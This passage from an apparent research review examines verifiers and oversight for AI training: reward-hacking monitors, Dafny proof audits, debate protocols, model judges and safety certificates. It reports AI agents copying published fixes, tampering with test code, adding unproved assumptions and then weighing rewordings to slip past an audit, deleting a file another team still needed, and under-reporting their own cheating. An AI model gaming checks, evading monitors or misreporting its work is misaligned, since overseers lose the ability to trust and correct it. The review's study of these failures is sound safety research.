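The team built an AI judge that explores the software and runs commands to decide whether each task's instructions are clear enough and whether its tests check what the instructions ask for. They compared its answers with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The version that scored best on judging the tests got 81 for that and 91 for judging the instructions. Judging the tests is harder because the AI has to work out from the code what they cover.

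Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Faulty tasks were also much more common among those the model never solved, so a long run of failures can mean that the verifier is rejecting good work. The filter makes mistakes too, but the model being trained can't exploit them, because the filter screens tasks before training starts and never scores the model's answers.

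### Monitoring how a solution came about

A program can pass even well-matched tests because the agent copied the published repair. The Qwen Team examined how often its model took shortcuts during training. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of runs. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of runs, and those passed 72.3% of the time. It tampered with the evaluation code in 8.3% of runs, but those passed only 41.5% of the time.

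Before training, the team had removed later changes from the software's history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. The team interprets the low pass rate after tampering as a sign that such precautions reduced the benefit of cheating. That may be right, but agents may also tamper mostly when they are stuck on a hard task, so the pass rate could be below average even if tampering helps.

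The team then added a monitor that reads the full record of each run, including commands, opened files and network use. If part of a run matches a known type of shortcut, the monitor reduces the reward for it. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer inspects a sample of new runs, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Shortcuts that keep appearing are added to the monitor's list for the next stretch, so the verifier automatically gets harder to exploit as the model changes.

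In the results, a solution that passes the tests is counted as hacked if it triggers the monitor and clean if it doesn't. The last column is the sum of the two.

| Benchmark | Clean, without → with monitor | Hacked, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
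| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The monitored model passed the tests less often than the unmonitored one, but it solved 50% more tasks without a detected shortcut. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse. Late in the unmonitored training run, clean solutions fell sharply while the pass rate could stay high.

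The main weakness of this result is that the same monitor provided both the training signal and the measurement. The model learned to avoid whatever the monitor detects, and any shortcut the monitor misses counts as a clean solution. The 0.56% is therefore the rate of detected cheating, and some of the rise in clean solutions could be undetected cheating. Measuring how much would require checking the clean solutions with a method not used in training.

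*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks and has a program record whenever an agent uses one. This removes the need for human inspectors or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. The program records only the use of planted loopholes, though, so an agent could avoid them all and still cheat in a way nobody anticipated.

### Web pages, users and whole programs

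Tests can't measure whether a web page looks good, so the Qwen Team first had an AI judge read each page's code and screenshots and score it against about 26 requirements. Across eight models, the judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91. But in 15,698 direct comparisons, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. A judge can rank models well because its errors average out over many pages. Reinforcement learning rewards individual pages, so those errors become errors in the reward.

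Models trained against static judges like this one learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team instead used a judge that tries the page out. One model plans clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and another model scores recordings of what happened, so code that does nothing visible no longer helps much. Training against this judge produced better pages, and their length stayed stable. When the team used the judge only to choose the best of four outputs as training examples, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

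The third kind of reward came from users. The team collected about 125,000 work sessions between its company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users usually just ask for the next thing. Training the model away from behaviour users had complained about raised its score on an internal benchmark to 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary imitation of the same sessions.

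The team didn't train a model to predict users' approval because it expected the coding model to exploit the predictor. This was sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that user feedback is hard to exploit. The sessions were old recordings, so the model couldn't learn what would please or mislead a live user.

For the largest tasks, an agent writes a whole software project from a description, and a second agent evaluates it. Early evaluators often read the code without running it. Some repaired the project's bugs before grading it, or explained away failed tests. Over four versions of the evaluator's instructions, the rate at which it picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with many more rules lowered the rate to 59.6%.

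The team used this evaluator to select training examples. Training on about 9,100 selected examples led to a benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random set of about the same size. Training on all 19,050 examples led to 24.8, so selection was mainly useful for training with less data. The evaluator chose the examples once and did not serve as a reward, so this experiment doesn't test its robustness either.

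### Does every fixed reward wear out?

The Qwen Team concludes from these experiments that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier along with the model. A reward can lose its value because the model learns to exploit the reward's mistakes, or because the model passes so often that the score no longer separates good work from better work.

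The evidence for the first problem comes from software tests and static web judges, because a model had a real opportunity to exploit those rewards. The claim is convincing for rewards like these, which approximate a goal that nobody has fully specified. Updating the verifier helps, but the team's AI reviewer can account only for shortcuts it recognises, so each update leaves an unknown number of others.

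The team also cites Rice's theorem in support, but the theorem still allows a verifier that never accepts a wrong output and sometimes rejects good work. Such a verifier can stay fixed forever, however capable the models become.

Proof checkers are the clearest case of a verifier that remains usable after models are trained against it. Ding and colleagues list several theorem-proving systems, including DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover, whose developers used a proof assistant's verdicts in training or search. A model may eventually prove every theorem in its training set, but then the developers need harder theorems and can keep the same checker. Kernel bugs, such as those found in Lean this year, are the exception, but developers can fix them without changing what counts as a proof.

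### Training against a program verifier

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer supplies a specification, a program and annotations. The annotations are intermediate facts that help the verifier prove that the program meets the specification on every input. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the program and annotations for a specification that the models weren't allowed to change.

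A model can cheat a verifier of this kind even if the verifier has no bugs. It can weaken the specification until the proof becomes easy, or add a statement that makes the verifier assume what was supposed to be proved. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues check every submission with an integrity audit that overrules the verifier. The audit compares the specification with the original and looks for assumptions and similar devices that the model has added.

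They also wanted the model to learn from failed attempts, because a group of attempts that all score zero gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce. Their reward therefore includes the weighted share of required proof steps that the verifier confirms. They count the required steps before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding trivial ones. The scores rank submissions as follows.

| Submission | Score |
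|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete but honest proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption added | −2 or lower |

After training, the largest model produced verified programs for 93.5% of new Dafny tasks, up from 66.1%. With the same set-up but a plain pass-or-fail reward, it reached 71.0%. On tasks drawn from real Python projects, using the verifier Nagini, its success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%.

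At the start of training on Dafny, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. The failure rate fell to near zero for the largest model, and on the Python tasks it ended at 0.4%. As in the Qwen study, the check that measured cheating was also part of the reward. The result is stronger here because the comparison of specifications counts any change to what the program must guarantee as a failure, so it doesn't depend on recognising a particular trick.

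The search for added assumptions is weaker because it can only find devices on a list of forbidden ones. In one recorded run, no program could meet the task's specification. The model worked this out and added an assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved. The audit detected the assumption, and on the next turn, the model considered whether different wording would get past the check. The heavy penalty discourages such attempts, but it can't discourage a method that the audit fails to detect.

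Partial credit gave models another way to score well without doing the task. In a related task, models had to write only the annotations, and the researchers inserted facts from a hidden reference proof to test whether the model's annotations implied them. The most natural way of inserting these facts allowed each one to be used in its own proof, so programs with meaningless annotations passed most of the tests. A different insertion method cut their pass rate by roughly two thirds. The researchers found the flaw by submitting deliberately worthless annotations, which is an easy check to run on any reward that gives partial credit.

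Ma and colleagues also asked the model to repair the real Python software. Nagini checked a simplified program representing the required behaviour, while each project's own hidden tests checked the repair. At best, 88.1% of the simplified programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the tests. About one repair in four still failed because the proof covered the simplified program and not the repair itself. Nagini is a sound verifier and remained reliable under training. Both pass rates had risen by 12 or 13 points, so training against it didn't widen the gap. But the reward also included the hidden tests, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with the verifier alone.

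### Verifiers that nobody read

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* describes training a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with a separate verifier for each statement. The researchers took university-level theorems and removed one condition from each, which usually makes the statement false. For each of 4,707 statements, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short program that checks whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

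The researchers first planned to test these programs by hand but gave up because judging the code was slow and subjective. Many of the programs used shortcuts that worked on the inputs that came up but would fail on some conceivable input. One of the researchers instead judged 177 counterexamples that the models had actually proposed, and agreed with the verifiers' decisions on 173 of them. The error rates given earlier are based on these decisions.

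This kind of audit directly measures the verifier's decisions, which are what training depends on. It can show that errors were uncommon in the situations it sampled. Two of the 101 acceptances it checked were wrong, but with a sample of this size the true share could be as high as 7%. If a model had found a trick that accounted for one acceptance in 1,000, the audit would have had only about a 10% chance of including an example.

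The audit also can't show that the verifiers are sound. All 177 decisions concerned statements held out for testing, so nobody audited the verifiers used in training, where a model could have learned to exploit a flaw in a particular verifier. The researchers attribute none of the four disputed decisions to faulty verifier code. That is hard to accept for one decision, where the verifier accepted a counterexample that didn't violate the conclusion, which the verifier was supposed to check.

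Training also put little pressure on these verifiers, because the model had only four billion parameters and made only 16 attempts at each statement in a training run. A larger model making thousands of attempts might find flaws that this one didn't. The study shows that unread verifiers can be good enough for a short training run, but a developer who trains for longer needs to audit them again with outputs from the newer model.

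Training a model on a verifier's verdicts can produce the wrong behaviour even when the verdicts are correct. One study compared a reward for complete success with one that also gave credit for meeting some of the conditions. Models trained with the two rewards were similarly successful at finding counterexamples. But when shown true theorems, the model trained on complete success recognised 66% of them, and the one trained with partial credit recognised 33%. Partial credit had rewarded the model for proposing a counterexample even when none existed.

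Partial credit helped greatly in the Dafny study, where an incomplete proof is a step towards a complete one. But in a search for a counterexample, an object that meets three conditions without violating the conclusion may be no closer to being one. Before giving partial credit, developers need to know whether partial success is progress towards a full solution, and whether the reward allows the model to report that a task is impossible.

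### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures for the Claude models and the two models at the bottom come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

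| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, asks whether these figures mean the end of reward hacking. Frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training, since capable models cheat at very different rates. But an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would still cheat about 80 times a day if it completed 10,000 tasks. The rates also come from 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers thought of, and a model could behave well in those and still exploit an unfamiliar verifier.

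Results depend heavily on the tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five slightly older models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs each. The runs were cybersecurity exercises, so the difference from Gray Swan's figures doesn't show how much the companies' models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the exercises, also asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model what it did is a poor substitute for inspecting its actions.

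Tests of single agents may also understate cheating in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, although agents rarely cheated when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. Rejected cheats can still spread if they stay in a shared record, so developers who run agents in teams should hide them as well as deny them a reward.

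## Can debate and assisted review verify work that no person can check alone?

Nobody can write tests that cover everything that matters about a research plan or a long contract. People's judgement sets the standard for such work, but the work may be too long or difficult for them to judge. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. In effect, these methods try to build a verifier from people who make mistakes and models that nobody fully trusts.

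### Pointing to the flaw

The main reason to hope that debate and assisted review can work is that evaluating is easier than producing in many areas, as Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other AI safety researchers. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose a phone they could never build. Leike accepts some exceptions, mainly from cryptography, but expects the principle to hold for academic research. The sporting example is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Leike points out, professional sport couldn't exist if nobody could tell who was good at it, so it was bound to fit the principle.

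Leike's proposal lets people evaluate the work with help from AI models. Suppose one model writes a large program and a second model looks for bugs in it. The second model reports that a certain input makes a certain line do the wrong thing. A person can try that input far more easily than they could have found the bug. Researchers call this kind of help "critique".

Leike describes an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries written by a model, by people, or by people who had planted a subtle flaw. Model-written critiques helped them find more flaws in all three kinds, though Leike calls the effect fairly subtle. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) cite earlier research finding that critics sometimes invent problems. They also note that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise, so critique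 may or may not keep up as models improve.

Measuring whether critique helps on real tasks is hard because nobody knows the right verdict. Leike recommends taking a real answer, adding a flaw, and showing each evaluator either the original or the altered version. Researchers can then compare how often evaluators find the flaw with and without an assistant's help. An audience member objected that the assistant might notice signs of the alteration without understanding the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent.

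Critique also has the limit described earlier for security reviews, because if the model reports no bug, the person has to trust that it searched properly. Leike suggests using further assistants to check the first one, but acknowledges that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust them. A model might detect that a task is too hard for its supervisors to check, and then act as if it were unsupervised.

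### Narrowing a long argument to one step

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that wins. This gives the second model an incentive to look carefully for errors in the first model's answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate about a large change to a program might go:

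1. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author works through the function on that input to show that the value is right.
3. The critic disputes a single step, where the function calls a library.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up which version the system runs, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

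The same method can shrink any argument made of a sequence of steps. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps. The author states what has been established by step 512, and the critic chooses the half they claim contains a mistake. They divide that half in the same way, and after ten choices one step is left for a person to judge. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, so a critic who knows where it is can always choose correctly. If every step is right, the critic will end up disputing a correct one and lose.

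### One disputed step in a complete argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) prove that debate can work without unrealistic effort from the honest side. In their simplest protocol, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other names one step, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to $T\log T$, while the number of human judgements stays constant. If human judgements are consistent, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

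A critic that has read a whole contract can point the judge straight to a single bad clause. This solves the problem of checking a long contract in which every clause has to be correct, which spot checks could not do.

In return, the guarantee depends on the critic. A sound verifier for certificates rejects a false claim whatever the prover does, but the judge in a debate is certain to reject one only if the critic plays the honest strategy. If both models overlook the same bad clause, or have some reason not to point it out, the judge never sees it.

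People also disagree, so the paper has a second protocol that treats each human judgement as a probability. For example, an author reviewing research on caffeine and learning might exclude a study and estimate that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the author wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

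This version requires the conclusion to be insensitive to small errors. If each judgement's probability changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than $K\varepsilon$. An average over many people's answers meets this condition with a small $K$. A conclusion that depends on whether an odd number of people said "yes" fails it, because changing one answer reverses the conclusion.

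The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, however, even $K=1$ requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of judgements grows, but not for estimating how many a real debate would need.

The result also makes the demanding assumptions that debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that people can check the whole written argument given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. They intend people to judge debates only during training. Once the system is in use, its users trust the author's answer unless the critic objects, so they depend on training having produced a critic that objects to wrong answers.

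### Errors that neither side can find

Narrowing an argument down step by step can avoid the enormous work of writing it out in full. But the method fails if the critic knows the argument is wrong but can't find the error.

For example, suppose a dishonest author claims that the product of two 1,000-digit primes is itself prime. The author divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Both models can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false, but they can't tell which without factoring the number. If the critic guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that really has no factors, and the author wins.

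Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In this example the judge could run the quick test, but most research plans have no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments, so debaters may produce them without intending to.

Their solution is to stop asking the critic to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, the two sides do the following:

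1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and assign no chance to all ten being true. These probabilities are consistent and let the estimator reject the prover's overall claim. The prover can't win because it doesn't know which subclaim is false either, so it can't predict whether any of the probabilities is too high or too low. This shared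 ignorance helps the estimator, whereas in the older protocol it helped the dishonest side.

The danger is that an estimator could defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

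$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon .$$

Suppose someone claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to remove the majority, so $\rho=4$ regardless of the number of studies. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so $\rho=10$.

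The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels in the debate and rewards run from −1 to 1. With five levels, that is about 1/4,000 for the drug claim and 1/1,000,000 for the claim that needs all ten parts. The training signal would be very weak in both cases.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If an argument is delicate, the estimator can win whether the argument is right or wrong, so the protocol rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. Soundness holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so it doesn't protect the user on every individual question. The estimator's effort also grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each level. Its bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

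An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

### Do debates help judges?

The theorems assume that a judge can settle the small question at the end of a debate. Most experiments test a less structured debate, in which a judge reads a short exchange and decides who is right. In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrank when the judges could read the text too, so some of the benefit had come from giving them evidence rather than helping them check it.

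*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people. The questions came from ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the subject. Other participants questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, a setup called consultancy.

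People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single model fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used language models as judges, and the table shows the results for models that were not given a starting belief.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
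| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The improvement for people is encouraging but far from what a verifier needs. The people who read debates started about ten points below those who questioned a single model, so they had more room to improve. Their final score corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92. With a sample that small, their true accuracy could be from about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

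When Carro and colleagues combined participants' answers in groups and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all individual judgements were right, but the most confident 28% were right 75% of the time. A system could act on those confident judgements and send the rest elsewhere, though about a quarter of the judgements it acted on would still be wrong.

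Letting judges discuss the debate did not help human judges, and in panels of copies of one model, judges tended to switch to the majority's answer. In three-judge panels of this kind, a lone correct judge abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge adopted it 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, which was clear with seven judges. This fits the earlier calculation that repeated checks add little when they share the same weaknesses.

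Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. They compared debate with consultancy, scoring the judges with a version of F1 that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate |
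|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, debate lowered false acceptance by 7 to 10 points and left false rejection about the same. The critics in these pairs were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less once it had the critic's opinion, which it treated as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

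Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit. This suggests that the debates helped mainly through critique, and little through the step-by-step narrowing that the theorems rely on.

Debate may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that adding a critic slowed a model's exploitation of a weaker judge on mathematics problems. But without a word limit, the critic learned to win by writing at length.

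### How reliable are models as reviewers?

Many developers skip debate and ask a model whether an output is right. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with 15 models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Every model solved the problems and reviewed the others' solutions without seeing the correct answers.

The reviewers recognised correct solutions more reliably when the problems were easy. Their ability to detect errors depended more on which model had made them, because stronger models' errors were much harder to spot. This can cancel out much of the benefit of a better generator. Suppose a weak model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the reviewer accepts 20% of those. A stronger model gets only 20 wrong, but the reviewer accepts half of them, so ten wrong answers get through in both cases. A reviewer's error rate measured on an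 older model's mistakes will therefore be too low for a newer model.

Models that were better at solving problems were usually better reviewers. But when the generator was strong and the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a reviewer than a 7-billion-parameter model. The models in this study are now old, so its exact rates are out of date.

*Trust but Verify* tested newer models in a dialogue. One model defended its answer to a multiple-choice question, and a second challenged the weakest part of the defence until it accepted or rejected the answer. Zhang and colleagues later calculated how often the reviewer accepted an answer that the first model never changed. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many subjects.

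| Questions | Answering model and reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |

On the harder questions, Haiku's acceptance was no longer a sign that an answer was right. Only about 15% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 22% of those it didn't accept, although the difference could be chance. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. The stronger pair's verdicts remained informative, so Haiku failed because it wasn't capable enough to judge these answers, not only because the questions were hard. The stronger reviewer still accepted more than a third of the wrong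 answers.

Models used as judges can also favour their own output, as Zhou and colleagues note, citing several earlier studies. A developer who asked such a model to choose between its own output and better work by a person might keep the worse one. Current models' work still needs a critical reviewer. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

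### What a human verifier must be able to do

These accuracy figures are averages, so they don't set an upper limit on how often a judge will accept a particular false claim. Zhang and colleagues, whose conference schedule example appeared earlier, work out what else must be true of a human verifier for such a limit to hold.

The first requirement is a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says in its defence. Let $q$ be the largest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. The second requirement is a known minimum probability, $c$, that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong will pass, so a false claim passes one check with probability at most

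$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q),$$

and passes $n$ checks with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. The claim and the records must stay fixed throughout, and the person must decide in advance how much evidence is enough.

When each check is weak, verification takes many checks, and even a small error rate in the person doing them can lead to correct work being rejected. Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser checks one at random each time, with a 90% chance of judging it correctly. To limit the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%, the organiser must require 332 passed checks. A correct schedule must also pass all 332, and the chance that the organiser makes no mistake in that many checks is practically zero. If the organiser is 99.9% reliable, 299 checks are enough, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is still only about 74%.

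A check that is more likely to expose errors helps far more than a longer review. Freivalds' test for a matrix product catches a wrong answer at least half the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues show that a person who runs five such tests will accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices by hand would be an exact check, but the person is more likely to make a mistake, which raises the limit on false acceptance to 6.2%.

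A critic's suggestions can still guide the review. In each round, the person can make a random check with a fixed probability and otherwise follow up whatever looks suspicious. The critic may help find more errors, but nobody has to trust it, because the guarantee comes entirely from the random checks.

$c$ is the hardest number to obtain. It has to hold at every point in the review, including when the person is tired or when the model presents accurate information in a confusing way. An average success rate across participants doesn't establish this, and nobody has measured whether people can meet this requirement. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

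## Can a verifier guarantee how a whole AI system behaves in the world?

The verifiers described so far judge finished outputs, such as proofs, programs or answers. An AI system that runs a pumping station takes thousands of actions, and whether each one is safe depends on what happens next. Opening a valve may be safe on a dry day but cause a flood on a wet one. A specification for such a system has to cover outcomes, and checking them in advance requires a description of how actions lead to them.

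Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build that description into the safety case for an AI system. Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, including how much risk society will tolerate.
- The verifier shows, by a proof or a limit on a probability, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

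The AI itself can remain a black box, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how anyone built it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't guarantee how an AI system will behave in the world. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That slightly overstates the evidence, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. The result also stops applying if driving conditions change, for example because other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

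### A certificate for a water tank

Suppose an AI controls the pump that drains a tank. The level starts at 0, and the tank overflows at 10. Each minute the AI picks a pump setting, and the level then rises or falls by one, except at level 0, where it rises by one or stays the same. The world model gives the probability of a rise for each level and setting. The specification allows at most a 2% chance of an overflow in 24 hours.

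The certificate is a score, $3^x$, for each level $x$. The verifier looks up the AI's setting at each of the ten levels below overflow and confirms that the probability of a rise, $p$, is at most 1/4. From any level between 1 and 9, the average score a minute later is then no higher than the current one:

$$p\cdot 3^{x+1}+(1-p)\cdot 3^{x-1}\le 3^x .$$

From level 0, the average rises from 1 to at most 1.5. So the average score grows by at most 0.5 a minute, and after $n$ minutes it is at most $1+n/2$. An overflow has a score of $3^{10}=59{,}049$. If overflows were too likely, they would push the average above its limit by themselves, which gives

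$$\Pr[\text{overflow within } n \text{ minutes}]\le\frac{1+n/2}{59{,}049} .$$

Over the 1,440 minutes in a day, this is about 1.2%, so the verifier accepts. When $p$ is always 1/4, the exact figure is about 0.8%. If the AI had chosen a setting at level 7 that gave a 40% chance of a rise, the average score there would have grown by about 875 in a minute, and the verifier would have rejected it.

Ten small checks therefore cover every possible sequence of events in the model. Simulating many days would give only an estimate and might miss a rare sequence.

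### The guarantee covers the model

If a storm makes a rise as likely as a fall, the tank overflows after 110 minutes on average, even though the certificate's mathematics is still correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If a system provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least

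$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

For the tank, even an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000 per minute leaves a 13.4% chance that the model fails at some point during the day. Adding the 1.2% gives a limit of about 14.6%, far above the 2% allowed. To stay within 2%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about five in a million. The proof can't supply that number, so people have to estimate it from experience, which is unreliable for rare storms.

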